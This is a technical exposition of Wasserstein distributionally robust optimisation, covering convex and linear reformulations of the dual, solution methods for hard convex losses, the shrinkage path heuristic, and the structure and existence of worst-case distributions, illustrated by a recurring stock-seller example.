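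At ε = 0, however, the infimum may not be attained. With one data point at 0 and the loss √|ξ| on the line, s(λ) = 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. For ε > 0, the dual is the minimum of λε + 1/(4λ), which is √ε, attained at λ = 1/(2√ε). This λ grows without limit as the radius shrinks to 0, but the worst-case expected loss still converges to the average loss on the data, which is 0.

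Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which V(ε) converges to V(0) as ε → 0, with a bound on the rate. Suppose that a continuous concave function φ with φ(0) = 0 satisfies ℓ(ξ) − ℓ(ξ̂_i) ≤ φ(‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖) for every data point and every ξ in Ξ. By Jensen's inequality, the average increase in loss is at most φ of the average distance moved, so V(ε) ≤ V(0) + φ(ε). For the square-root loss, φ(r) = √r and the bound is exact.

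At ε = 0 the worst case is just an average over N points, which can be computed without duality, but the failure there also affects small positive radii. Suppose that a seller pays a penalty whenever demand exceeds a stock of 100 crates, and that one recorded demand is exactly 100. This observation incurs no penalty, but at any positive radius the worst case counts it as a shortage, because an arbitrarily small move takes it past 100. Recorded data are often rounded, so they can easily land on such thresholds. If demand truly comes in whole crates, restricting Ξ to whole numbers solves the problem. The shortest move that triggers the penalty then has length 1, so the worst case approaches the average loss on the data as ε shrinks to 0.

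## Turning the dual into a linear or convex program

A firm that has to choose x as well as λ would like to give a solver one program with finitely many variables and constraints. The dual already has finitely many variables, but it still contains one inequality for every data point and every ξ in Ξ:

s_i ≥ ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn replace these with finitely many inequalities when Ξ is closed and convex and the loss is a maximum of K concave functions, ℓ(ξ) = max over k ≤ K of ℓ_k(ξ). The seller's loss from the earlier example has this form with K = 2, since it is the larger of 3(ξ − 5) and 5 − ξ.

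### A plane between a dome and a cone

A maximum lies below a bound exactly when each of its pieces does, so the pieces can be treated one at a time. For piece k and data point i the condition is

ℓ_k(ξ) ≤ s_i + λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖ for every ξ in Ξ.

The graph of the right side is an upward-opening cone with its tip at height s_i above the data point and sides of slope λ. The left side is concave, so if its graph lies under the cone, a plane fits between the two. The infinitely many inequalities therefore hold exactly when such a plane exists, and describing a plane takes only m + 1 numbers.

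The algebra runs as follows. The dual norm of the dual norm is the original norm, so

λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖ = max over ‖z‖∗ ≤ λ of ⟨z, ξ − ξ̂_i⟩.

In other words, the cone is the upper envelope of all planes through its tip with steepness at most λ. With this substitution the condition becomes

sup over ξ in Ξ of min over ‖z‖∗ ≤ λ of [ℓ_k(ξ) − ⟨z, ξ − ξ̂_i⟩] ≤ s_i.

Here z is chosen after ξ. Choosing it before ξ cannot lower the value, and a classical minimax theorem shows that the value stays the same, because the bracket is concave and upper semicontinuous in ξ and linear in z, and z ranges over a closed, bounded and convex set. After the swap, the condition is that the minimum over z of the supremum over ξ is at most s_i. This holds exactly when some z makes the supremum at most s_i, so z can be made a variable of the program, with one vector z_ik for each data point i and piece k.

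The supremum over ξ is still there, and the conjugate function gives it a name. The conjugate of a function f is

f*(z) = sup over ξ of [⟨z, ξ⟩ − f(ξ)].

If f is convex, ⟨z, ξ⟩ − f*(z) is the highest affine function of slope z that stays below f, so the conjugate records f through its tangent planes. The support function of Ξ, σ_Ξ(ν) = sup over ξ in Ξ of ⟨ν, ξ⟩, plays the same part for the set. Replacing z by −z, which leaves its norm unchanged, turns the supremum into the conjugate of −ℓ_k restricted to Ξ. Up to a technical closure operation, that conjugate is the cheapest way to split the slope z into a part z − ν for the loss and a part ν for the set. The result is Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's Theorem 4.2. For every ε ≥ 0, the worst-case expectation equals the optimal value of

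minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i over λ, s_i, z_ik and ν_ik, subject to

[−ℓ_k]*(z_ik − ν_ik) + σ_Ξ(ν_ik) − ⟨z_ik, ξ̂_i⟩ ≤ s_i and ‖z_ik‖∗ ≤ λ, for every i ≤ N and k ≤ K.

The pieces ℓ_k must also be upper semicontinuous, and none may equal −∞ on all of Ξ. The program is convex because conjugates and support functions are suprema of affine functions. It has 1 + N + 2mNK variables. The blocks for different data points share only λ, and also x if the firm optimises over x. Solvers can therefore split the work by data point, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn expect this to speed up large problems substantially.

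In the seller's example with ε = 1.5, the optimal λ was 7/3, and s_i for the demand of 6 was 5.67. The cone for this demand has its tip at height 5.67 and reaches 15 at a demand of 10, where it touches the piece 3(ξ − 5). The plane here is the line through these two points. Its slope is 7/3 and the piece's slope is 3, so the line does not fall below the piece only because demand cannot exceed 10.

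### Piecewise affine losses

Let the pieces be affine, ℓ_k(ξ) = ⟨a_k, ξ⟩ + b_k, and let Ξ be a polytope {ξ : Cξ ≤ d} with p inequalities. An affine function has only one slope, so its conjugate is finite at a single point, which forces z_ik = ν_ik − a_k. Linear-programming duality rewrites σ_Ξ(ν) as the minimum of ⟨γ, d⟩ over vectors γ ≥ 0 with Cᵀγ = ν. Substituting both gives

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i over λ, s_i and γ_ik ≥ 0, subject to

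b_k + ⟨a_k, ξ̂_i⟩ + ⟨γ_ik, d − Cξ̂_i⟩ ≤ s_i and ‖Cᵀγ_ik − a_k‖∗ ≤ λ, for every i and k.

The first two terms are the value of piece k at the data point. The vector d − Cξ̂_i is the slack, the room between the data point and each boundary of Ξ. If every γ_ik is 0, the boundaries have no effect, λ has to be at least the steepness of every piece, and the value is the average loss plus ε times the largest steepness. A positive γ_ik lowers the steepness that λ has to cover but adds a term proportional to the slack. For the seller at ε = 1.5, the multiplier on the constraint ξ ≤ 10 is 2/3 for the steep piece, which cuts the slope from 3 to 7/3. At the demand of 6, where the slack is 4 crates, it adds (2/3) · 4 = 2.67 to the loss of 3, which gives the 5.67 in the earlier table.

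The program has 1 + N + NKp variables, and its size doesn't depend on the radius. Whether it is linear depends on the norm that measures distance. If this is the 1-norm, the dual norm is the ∞-norm, and each norm constraint becomes 2m linear inequalities. If it is the ∞-norm, the dual is the 1-norm, and each constraint needs m extra variables and 2m + 1 linear inequalities. The Euclidean norm is its own dual and gives second-order cone constraints, which are convex but not linear, and which standard solvers accept. For 100 data points, 2 pieces and 10 uncertain quantities, each with a lower and an upper limit, the 1-norm version has 4,101 variables. Besides the sign conditions on γ_ik, it has 200 inequalities for the s_i and 4,000 for the norms.

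If the slopes a_k and intercepts b_k depend linearly on x and the feasible set is convex, x becomes another variable and the firm solves a single convex program. When the loss is instead the *minimum* of K affine functions, it is concave and counts as one piece, so the program has only one block per data point. But each block contains weights θ_i on the K functions, and if the slopes depend on x, the constraints contain products of θ_i and x, so the program is no longer convex. Solving it with x fixed still gives the worst case for that decision.

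### The probability of a fixed event

An engineer may want the worst-case probability that a system leaves its safe region. Let the safe region be an open polytope, the set where ⟨a_k, ξ⟩ < b_k for every k ≤ K. The loss is 1 outside the region and 0 inside, so it is the maximum of K + 1 concave functions. For each k, one function equals 1 on the half-space ⟨a_k, ξ⟩ ≥ b_k and −∞ elsewhere, and the last function is the constant 0. Because the region is open, a point on a face counts as a failure, which makes each function upper semicontinuous. Each half-space must also meet Ξ, or its function would be −∞ everywhere on Ξ.

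Theorem 4.2 then gives a program with a number θ_ik ≥ 0 and a vector γ_ik ≥ 0 for each data point and face, in which every s_i is nonnegative and

1 − θ_ik(b_k − ⟨a_k, ξ̂_i⟩) + ⟨γ_ik, d − Cξ̂_i⟩ ≤ s_i and ‖θ_ik a_k − Cᵀγ_ik‖∗ ≤ λ.

If Ξ is the whole space, the γ terms vanish and the best choice for a safe data point is θ_ik = λ/‖a_k‖∗. The program then reduces to Blanchet and Murthy's formula in terms of distances from failure. The linear program extends this formula to bounded supports, where the nearest failure point may lie outside Ξ.

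The largest probability of landing *inside* a closed polytope is the value of a smaller program with one block per data point, because a constant on a convex set is a single concave piece. This version applies when failure means that several things go wrong at once, such as high demand together with low supply. Both programs treat the event as fixed. If the firm's decision x moves the polytope's faces, θ_ik multiplies x and the program is no longer convex, so chance constraints on decisions need other methods.

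### Decisions in two stages

Many decisions can be adjusted later. For example, a firm books warehouse space now, learns ξ, and then chooses the cheapest shipping plan y. The loss is the optimal value of this second-stage linear program, and how it varies with ξ depends on where ξ enters the program.

Suppose that freight rates are uncertain, so that ℓ(ξ) is the minimum of ⟨y, Qξ⟩ over plans with Wy ≥ h. For a fixed plan the cost is linear in ξ, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The loss is therefore a single piece, and if the set of feasible plans is nonempty and bounded, the worst-case expectation is the optimal value of

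minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i over λ, s_i, y_i and γ_i ≥ 0, subject to

⟨y_i, Qξ̂_i⟩ + ⟨γ_i, d − Cξ̂_i⟩ ≤ s_i, Wy_i ≥ h and ‖Qᵀy_i − Cᵀγ_i‖∗ ≤ λ, for every i.

SAA also computes one plan y_i for each data point. The robust version adds the norm constraint, which penalises plans whose cost is sensitive to freight rates. The program grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

Now suppose that demand is uncertain and appears on the right-hand side, so that ℓ(ξ) is the minimum of ⟨q, y⟩ over plans y with Wy ≥ Hξ + h. By linear-programming duality, ℓ(ξ) is also the maximum of ⟨θ, Hξ + h⟩ over θ ≥ 0 with Wᵀθ = q. If the set of such θ is nonempty and bounded, a vertex attains the maximum, so ℓ is a maximum of affine functions, one per vertex. The linear program for piecewise affine losses still applies, but K is now the number of vertices, which can be exponential in the number of inequalities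 defining the set. SAA does not need to enumerate the vertices, because it needs a shipping plan only for each observed demand, whereas the robust problem must cover every demand in Ξ.

| Loss as a function of ξ | Blocks per data point | Still convex when x enters linearly |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of K affine functions | K | Yes |
| Minimum of K affine functions | 1 | No |
| Leaving an open polytope with K faces | K | No |
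| Landing in a closed polytope | 1 | No |
| Two stages, uncertain costs | 1 | Yes, if x enters the right-hand side |
| Two stages, uncertain right-hand side | One per vertex, possibly exponentially many | Yes |

### Sums over many items

The number of pieces can grow exponentially even in a simple problem. If a seller of T products pays for shortage or surplus on each one, the total loss is a sum of T terms with two pieces each. Written as a single maximum, this loss has 2^T pieces, which is more than a million for 20 products.

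Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid the explosion when the transport cost is a sum over products too, as it is under the 1-norm, and when each product's demand has its own support set. For a given λ, the inner maximisation then splits by product:

s_i(λ) = Σ over t of sup over ξ_t of [ℓ_t(ξ_t) − λ|ξ_t − ξ̂_it|].

λ is the only variable that links the products. With K concave pieces per product, the program needs on the order of NKT variables and constraints, whereas the direct formulation needs K^T pieces. For 20 products with upper and lower limits on demand and 15 data points, the linear program needs about 1,500 variables. This split is not possible under the Euclidean norm, because the square root links the products.

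At the same radius, the 1-norm ball is smaller than the Euclidean one. A firm can adjust the radius, but the two balls will still have different shapes.

### Smooth convex losses on a bounded support

The hard case is a loss that is convex in ξ and has too many affine pieces to list, such as a squared error. Unlike with a concave loss, there need not be a plane between the graph of the loss and the cone. The inner problem maximises ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖, a difference of two convex functions, which can have many separate local maxima. At λ = 0 it maximises a convex function over Ξ. If Ξ is a box in m dimensions, the maximum is at one of its 2^m corners. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann, 2026) traces the hardness to a 1991 theorem by Pardalos and Vavasis. The theorem shows that quadratic minimisation over linear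 constraints is NP-hard even when the objective curves downwards in only one direction, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The boundary of Ξ can make the dual hard to reformulate as a linear or convex program. When Ξ is the whole space and the loss is convex with Lipschitz constant L, the worst-case expectation is exactly the average loss on the data plus Lε. If λ is below L, then somewhere the loss rises by more than λ per unit of distance in some direction. A convex loss keeps rising at least that fast further along the same line, so every s_i is infinite. If λ is at least L, moving probability never pays and each s_i is the loss at its data point, so the best λ is L. If the loss has only a few affine pieces, the reformulation is easy on any polytope.

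The plane still gives an upper bound, because any plane that lies above the loss on Ξ, starts at height s_i and has steepness at most λ guarantees that the original inequalities hold. Corollary 4.3 of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn shows, without assuming concavity, that the optimal value of the convex program with the conjugate of −ℓ_k restricted to Ξ is never below the worst-case expectation. For convex losses, Meng and colleagues note that the size of this bound typically grows exponentially with the dimension of ξ, since the plane has to lie above the loss at every corner of Ξ.

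The bound can be very loose. For the seller's loss at ε = 0.5, the true worst case is 3.83, but treating the loss as one convex function instead of two affine pieces gives a bound of 9.5. The loss is 5 at ξ = 0 and 15 at ξ = 10, so the lowest line above it on [0, 10] is 5 + ξ. This line has heights 7, 9 and 11 at the three data points, which average 9, and its slope of 1 times the radius adds 0.5. Shrinking the radius to zero lowers the bound only to 9, although the average loss on the data is 2.33. The bound depends on the loss only through the lowest concave function above it, so the loss should be cut into as many concave pieces as the solver can handle before anyone relies on the bound.

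### Cutting surfaces

Another approach keeps the infinitely many constraints and generates them as needed. *Decomposition Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2017) assumes a compact Ξ and a loss that is Lipschitz in ξ. Its exchange method first solves the program using only the constraints from a finite list of points ξ for each data point. For each data point, it then searches Ξ for the point that most violates the corresponding inequality at the resulting x, λ and s_i, adds the violated constraints and solves again. These searches are independent. The method reaches any desired accuracy after finitely many rounds, even if the loss is not convex in x.

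For losses that are convex in x, Luo and Mehrotra use a central cutting-surface method, which adds the curved constraint itself instead of the flat approximation used by older methods. A centrality parameter controls each step, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The support may include integer variables. Restricting the support is natural for medical data, since heart rate and blood pressure cannot take arbitrary values.

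The method was tested on a robust version of logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The search typically took 20 to 50 rounds to reach five-digit precision. The method added 3 to 10 times as many constraints as there were training samples, and the whole run took up to about 100 times as long as ordinary logistic regression. On eleven public data sets with 50 to 150 training samples, the robust model predicted significantly better in 24 of 44 comparisons and significantly worse in 7, without a significant difference in the other 13.

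The method relies on a separation oracle, a routine that finds the most violated constraint. For a convex loss, finding that constraint is the NP-hard problem described above. Cutting surfaces keep the number of these searches small, and in low dimensions a global solver can handle each one, but the problem remains NP-hard.

### Smoothing the inner maximum

One can also replace the inner maximum with a soft version that a computer estimates by sampling. Draw random points ζ from a normal distribution centred at ξ̂_i with variance σ² in each coordinate, and use

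τ log E[exp((ℓ(x, ζ) − λ c(ξ̂_i, ζ))/τ)]

in place of s_i(λ), where c is the transport cost and τ > 0 is a temperature. If the bracket takes the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, the formula gives 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.93 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the maximum of 1 as τ falls to 0. The function is smooth in x and λ, so gradient methods apply, and the loss needs no special form in ξ. Sinkhorn DRO, by Wang, Gao and Xie, belongs to this family and puts the entropy term into the transport distance itself. The price is that a soft maximum never exceeds the true one, so with samples from Ξ the smoothed objective lies below the exact dual value at the same λ and loses its role as an upper bound over the original ball.

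*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) extends this approach to feasible sets that are hard to describe, such as the flows on a road network. It uses a form of the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs only a routine for minimising a linear function over the feasible set. Each iteration takes a few data points, draws random perturbations around each, and averages the gradients of the loss, weighted in proportion to the exponential above so that damaging perturbations count most. It blends this average with the gradient from earlier iterations to reduce noise, minimises the linear function with the blended gradient over the feasible set, and moves part of the way towards the minimiser. The linear step is a shortest-path computation on a road network and a classical greedy algorithm for spanning trees, which connect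 all points of a network without loops.

Villuendas and colleagues prove that the expected error after t iterations is at most a constant divided by the cube root of t + 9, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many iterations. The proof assumes a transport cost comparable to squared distance, which makes the ambiguity set a type-2 ball, whereas the duality theorem above uses a type-1 ball. The radius must also exceed a multiple of σ² times the dimension, because otherwise the random perturbations alone would use up the transport budget. The constant contains a factor that grows exponentially with the ratio of the loss to τ. In their traffic experiment, τ was 0.001 and total travel times ran into the hundreds of thousands, so the bound is too large to be useful there, and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

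That experiment routed traffic through the Sioux Falls network, with 24 nodes and 76 links, under uncertain travel conditions. The SAA solution had lower travel times on the training data. On test data from a deliberately shifted distribution, its average travel time was 1.92 million, against 1.04 million for the robust solution. For spanning trees on 50 points, with costs that depend on pairs of edges, the robust solution also did better on average under a shift, at every network density they tried. They add that SAA generalises well in tightly constrained problems, where there are few feasible solutions to overfit with. Because these comparisons were with SAA under a deliberate shift, they are better evidence that robustness helps when conditions change than that this algorithm outperforms other robust ones.

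### The shrinkage path

All of these methods solve the problem for one radius at a time. Firms usually choose the radius by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, solve the robust problem on the rest for each candidate radius, and keep the radius whose decisions did best on the held-back part. With five folds and 30 candidate radii, they must solve 150 robust problems.

Meng and colleagues replace this with a search along a line. One end is the SAA decision x(0). The other is the decision x(∞) of classical robust optimisation, which minimises the largest loss over Ξ. Their heuristic considers only the decisions

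x_t = (1 − t) x(0) + t x(∞), with t between 0 and 1.

For a given radius, the method computes the worst-case expected loss of x_t on a grid of values of t and returns the x_t with the lowest. Each t requires N separate inner maximisations, which are still hard for convex losses but are no longer nested in an optimisation over x. The saving is larger in cross-validation, because the line does not depend on the radius. The firm solves for the robust end of the line once, solves SAA for each fold, and picks the t with the lowest average loss on the held-back data, with no worst-case evaluation. If the set of feasible decisions is convex, every x_t is feasible.

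The robust end is NP-hard to compute when the loss is convex in ξ, but Meng and colleagues argue that cutting-plane methods routinely solve it in practice, and it has to be solved only once.

Their first guarantee covers losses of the form L(⟨ξ, x⟩) with L convex and Lipschitz, under Euclidean distance and a support of diameter D. The worst-case expectation of the best x_t exceeds the robust optimum by at most

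ε (1 − ε/D) Lip(L) ‖x(0)‖₂ for ε ≤ D, and by nothing for larger ε.

Let J(ε) be the optimal robust value at radius ε. At this radius, the worst-case expected loss of x(0) is at most J(0) + ε Lip(L)‖x(0)‖₂, by the Lipschitz bound. The worst-case loss of x(∞) is at most J(D), since a ball of radius D contains every distribution on Ξ. The worst-case loss is convex in x, so for x_t = (1 − t)x(0) + t x(∞) with t = ε/D, it is at most (1 − t)(J(0) + ε Lip(L)‖x(0)‖₂) + tJ(D). By the duality theorem, the worst-case loss of each fixed x is concave in ε, so J, the minimum over x, is also concave and J(ε) ≥ (1 − t)J(0) + tJ(D). Subtracting shows that x_t is suboptimal by at most ε(1 − ε/D) Lip(L)‖x(0)‖₂.

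Meng and colleagues construct an instance for each radius that attains the bound, and correctly conclude that the heuristic is nearly optimal for small radii. The SAA decision is also nearly optimal there, with a gap of at most ε Lip(L)‖x(0)‖₂. The path multiplies this bound by 1 − ε/D, which is only a 10% reduction when the radius is a tenth of the diameter.

For losses that are quadratic over the relevant range, on the whole space, a sharper result shows when a straight path is a poor substitute for the exact robust solution. In this case the robust end of the path is the zero decision, so the path shrinks all directions equally, while the exact solution shrinks them at different rates. The two coincide if the data vary equally in every direction. As the ratio κ of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the data's second-moment matrix grows, the worst gap rises towards about 0.09 times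 the largest eigenvalue times ‖x(0)‖₂². When κ = 4, the path's worst gap is at most 56% as large as that from picking the better of the two ends, but this advantage vanishes as κ grows. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic is unnecessary in these settings, because the robust problem is easy to solve directly.

For harder problems they compute a lower bound on the optimum for each instance. They mix P̂_N with a worst-case distribution Q∞ of the fully robust problem, giving Q∞ the weight ε/d_W(P̂_N, Q∞), capped at 1. The mixture is in the ball, so the lowest expected loss any decision can achieve under it is at most J(ε). Computing this lower bound takes one ordinary stochastic program with finitely many scenarios. The heuristic's best x_t is suboptimal by at most the gap between its value and the lower bound. The gap is zero at radius zero and again once the ball contains Q∞.

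The first experiment was a newsvendor problem with 8 to 20 products, 15 data points, demands in a box and Euclidean distance. Meng and colleagues drew the test demands from a contaminated distribution, in which each product's demand was uniform over its range with probability 0.2, because SAA is already strong when training and test data match. They ran 100 random repetitions and evaluated each decision on 50,000 test samples. The heuristic achieved 85–110% of the median improvement of Wasserstein DRO over SAA, depending on the number of products. This figure can exceed 100% because cross-validation on 15 points often picks a poor radius. Up to 15 products, Wasserstein and Sinkhorn DRO were marginally better than the heuristic. At 20 products, the heuristic beat Wasserstein DRO and was slightly behind Sinkhorn DRO. Penalising large order quantities, a form of regularisation that takes less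 computation, did worse than plain SAA.

The heuristic ran about a thousand times faster than the exact methods. At 20 products, the exact convex program ran out of its 64 GB of memory, and only a cutting-plane version finished within the 72-hour limit. Part of this gap comes from the choice of distance, because under the 1-norm the same 20-product problem splits by product into the linear program with about 1,500 variables, which a laptop would solve quickly. The newsvendor problem is therefore a convenient test of the quality of the decisions, but a weaker test of whether the heuristic is needed.

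In the second experiment, a clinic fixes the lengths of 8 to 20 appointments before it knows how long each will take. The loss depends on the squares of waiting time, idle time and overtime. It is convex in the durations and has infinitely many affine pieces, so the methods behind Theorem 4.2 give no exact finite program. With 10 data points and test data from the training distribution, the heuristic achieved 45–70% of the median improvement of Wasserstein DRO over SAA. It beat SAA at every size and was three to four orders of magnitude faster than Wasserstein and Sinkhorn DRO. Penalties on long appointments made almost no difference.

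On the 20-appointment instance, the upper and lower bounds were close at all 30 radii tested. The upper bound is not strictly guaranteed, however, because Meng and colleagues estimated the inner maxima with a local search from several starting points, which can miss the true maximum and so understate the worst case. They used the same search to generate the cuts for the Wasserstein DRO benchmark, so the "exact" solutions in this experiment are also approximate.

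## What the worst-case distributions look like

The dual gives the worst-case expectation, but a decision-maker may also want the worst-case distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recover it from a second convex program in their Theorem 4.4. Like Theorem 4.2, this theorem covers losses that are maxima of K concave pieces ℓ_k.

### Splitting and moving the mass

The program describes a transport plan that splits the mass 1/N at each data point ξ̂_i into K fractions α_i1, …, α_iK, which add up to 1. The fraction α_ik moves to a single point ξ_ik, where piece k gives the loss.

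One destination per piece is enough. Suppose a plan sends two parts of the same mass to places where the same piece gives the loss. Sending both parts to the weighted average of the two places does not lower the expected loss, because the piece is concave, or raise the average distance, because a norm is convex. Gao and Kleywegt use this merging step to derive the program from the structure of worst-case distributions, while Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtain it as the dual of the program in Theorem 4.2.

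In this form the problem multiplies shares by distances, so it is not convex. The remedy is to replace each destination by the share times the displacement, q_ik = α_ik(ξ̂_i − ξ_ik). The program becomes

maximise (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k α_ik ℓ_k(ξ̂_i − q_ik/α_ik) over α_ik ≥ 0 and q_ik, subject to

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k ‖q_ik‖ ≤ ε, Σ_k α_ik = 1 and ξ̂_i − q_ik/α_ik in Ξ, for every i and k.

The budget is now a sum of norms, and each term of the objective is jointly concave in α_ik and q_ik. If a share α_ik is zero, q_ik must be zero. Every feasible solution gives a distribution in the ball, with probability α_ik/N at ξ̂_i − q_ik/α_ik, and an optimal solution gives a worst-case distribution. If the program has no optimal solution, a sequence of feasible solutions gives distributions whose expected losses approach the worst case.

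### The seller's worst cases

In the seller's example, moving probability to a demand of 10 adds the most loss per crate of distance from the data point 6, then from 4, and the least from 2, so the opponent starts with the point 6. At ε = 0.5, he can move probability 1/8 over the 4 crates from 6 to 10, which uses the whole budget and leaves 5/24 at 6. At ε = 1.5, he can move the whole third at 6, which uses 4/3 of the 1.5. With the remaining 1/6, he can move probability 1/36 over the 6 crates from 4 to 10.

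| Demand | Loss | Probability in the data | Worst case, ε = 0.5 | Worst case, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 11/36 |
| 6 | 3 | 1/3 | 5/24 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 1/8 | 13/36 |
| Expected loss | | 2.33 | 3.83 | 6.72 |

The expected losses equal the dual values, so by weak duality no distribution in either ball does worse.

The worst case at ε = 0.5 is not unique. The loss rises by 3 per crate from 6 to 10, so moving the whole third from 6 to 7.5 uses the same budget and adds the same loss as moving an eighth to 10. The convex program returns the distribution with 7.5, because 6 and 10 lie on the same piece and each piece has only one destination. For a seller, planning for a one-in-eight chance of a demand of 10 is quite different from planning for a one-in-three chance of 7.5, but both distributions give the same expected loss. At ε = 1.5 the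 worst case is unique.

Gao and Kleywegt show that the same greedy rule applies to failure probabilities. Suppose four data points lie at distances 1, 2, 5 and 9 from the nearest failure, and ε = 1. Moving the two nearest points into failure uses ¾ of the budget, and the rest is enough to move a fifth of the third point's mass. The worst-case probability of failure is (1 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.55.

### How many points the worst case needs

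In both examples the opponent splits the mass of at most one data point. More generally, Gao and Kleywegt prove that if the loss is upper semicontinuous and a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which N − 1 data points each keep their mass together, whether it moves or stays, and the remaining point splits its mass between at most two places. Such a distribution puts mass on at most N + 1 points.

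*On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2021) gives a shorter proof based on counting constraints. A transport plan must satisfy N equations, which fix the mass leaving each data point at 1/N, and one budget constraint. A linear program with N + 1 equations that has an optimal solution also has one with at most N + 1 nonzero variables, and a similar theorem covers the infinitely many possible destinations here. If every worst-case distribution leaves part of the budget unused, the ball contains a distribution that puts all its probability on a maximiser of the loss, so one point suffices. For the seller, this happens when ε exceeds 6.

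Wozabal's 2012 program relied on a looser bound of N + 3 points, which Owhadi and Scovel reduced to N + 2 in 2017. The bound N + 1 is the best possible in general. For example, for a seller with a single recorded demand of 4, the same stock of 5 and ε = 3, moving half the probability to 10 gives an expected loss of 8. The worst one-point distribution in the ball, at a demand of 7, gives only 6. Kuhn and colleagues note that N points are enough for a concave loss on a bounded convex support.

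Because only one data point needs splitting, ordinary robust optimisation can approximate the worst case. Gao and Kleywegt replace each data point with M copies of mass 1/(NM), each of which must move as a whole, and maximise the average loss over all placements of the copies within the transport budget. If the loss grows at most linearly in both directions and the dual objective is finite for some multiplier below λ⋆, the result falls short of the true worst case by at most a constant divided by NM. For the seller at ε = 1.5, one copy per point gives 6.5. Twelve copies give the exact value of 6.72, because each copy then has mass 1/36, the same as the smaller piece of the split point.

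### When no distribution attains the worst case

A worst-case distribution may not exist, as an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn shows. Suppose the only data point is 0, ξ ranges over the whole real line and the loss is max(0, ξ − 1). Moving probability 1/k from 0 to εk gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance ε from the empirical one, with an expected loss of ε − 1/k if εk is at least 1. For ε = 0.5, a tenth of the probability at 5 gives 0.4, a hundredth at 50 gives 0.49 and a thousandth at 500 gives 0.499. The supremum over the ball of radius ε is ε, but no distribution in the ball attains it. The loss is strictly below |ξ| everywhere except at 0, so any distribution with some probability away from 0 has an expected loss strictly below its average distance from 0, which is at most ε.

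Whether a worst case exists can depend on small details of the loss. Gao and Kleywegt compare two losses on ξ ≥ 0, again with one data point at 0:

1 + ξ − 1/(1 + ξ) and 1 + ξ + 1/(1 + ξ).

The two loss functions are almost identical far from the data. The one with the minus sign is concave, so the worst-case distribution puts all the probability at ε. The one with the plus sign is convex, and distributions approach the supremum of 2 + ε only by moving a vanishing share of the probability ever further from the data.

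Yue and colleagues prove that the ball is weakly compact, so missing limits cannot explain this. Weak compactness means that every sequence of distributions in the ball has a subsequence that converges to a distribution in the ball, in the sense that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. The main step of the proof bounds the probability far from a fixed point. The average distance from that point is below the same constant C for every distribution in the ball, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction δ of the probability lies further away than C/δ.

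In the counterexample, the sequence therefore converges weakly to the point mass at the data point, because the mass moved away from it tends to zero. (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write that the sequence has no weak limit, but the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges to its value at 0.) The expected losses along the sequence approach ε, but the expected loss at the limit is 0, because weak convergence does not generally preserve the expectation of a loss that keeps growing linearly.

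Several conditions rule this out for an upper semicontinuous loss:

- The support set is closed and bounded.
- The loss is concave and the support set is closed and convex.
- The loss grows more slowly than distance, meaning that ℓ(ξ) ≤ c(1 + ‖ξ‖^r) for some c and some r strictly between 0 and 1.

The last condition comes from Yue and colleagues. Under it, the mass beyond a distance R adds at most a constant times 1/R^(1−r) to the expected loss, so its contribution goes to zero as R grows. The condition covers failure probabilities and every other bounded loss, but not a loss that grows linearly.

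Gao and Kleywegt give a necessary and sufficient condition, but checking it requires the optimal dual multiplier λ⋆. Let κ be the growth rate of the loss, the value below which the dual objective is infinite. If some minimiser λ⋆ exceeds κ, a worst case exists. If κ is positive and is the only minimiser, a worst case exists exactly when every data point has a destination that maximises the loss minus κ times the distance moved, and the opponent can use up the budget exactly by choosing among these destinations. In the counterexample, κ and λ⋆ are both 1, and the only maximising choice is to stay, which uses none of the budget, so no worst case exists.

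For a maximum of affine functions on the whole space, a worst-case distribution exists exactly when some data point already lies on one of the steepest pieces. If the seller's demand were unbounded, the point 6 would lie on the piece with slope 3, and moving its mass to 7.5 would still attain the worst case at ε = 0.5. If the recorded demands were only 2 and 4, no worst-case distribution would exist. Quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile instead of the mean, follows the same pattern because its loss has different slopes for predictions that are too high and too low. For quantiles below the median, the explicit type-1 worst case in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) requires some data on or below the fitted line, the side where the loss is steeper.

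### Are these distributions too implausible?

A worst-case distribution that puts a thousandth of the probability at a demand of 500 crates is an odd thing to plan for. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that type-1 balls may contain distributions so dispersed that they no longer resemble the data, which makes the method too cautious. This can happen because the budget limits only the average distance that probability moves, so moving all of it by half a crate uses the same amount of the budget as moving a thousandth of it by 500 crates.

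A type-∞ Wasserstein ball limits how far any probability mass can move, so all of it stays within ε of the data. This excludes every distribution with unbounded support. A type-2 ball excludes distributions with infinite variance. Li and Mao consider this a serious drawback in finance, where extreme returns matter.

Coherent Wasserstein metrics offer a compromise by summarising the distances moved with a coherent risk measure. Such measures include the average, the maximum and conditional value-at-risk, which could be, for example, the average distance over the tenth of the probability that moves furthest. With that choice, moving everything by half a crate still gives a distance of 0.5, but moving a thousandth of the probability by 500 crates gives 5.

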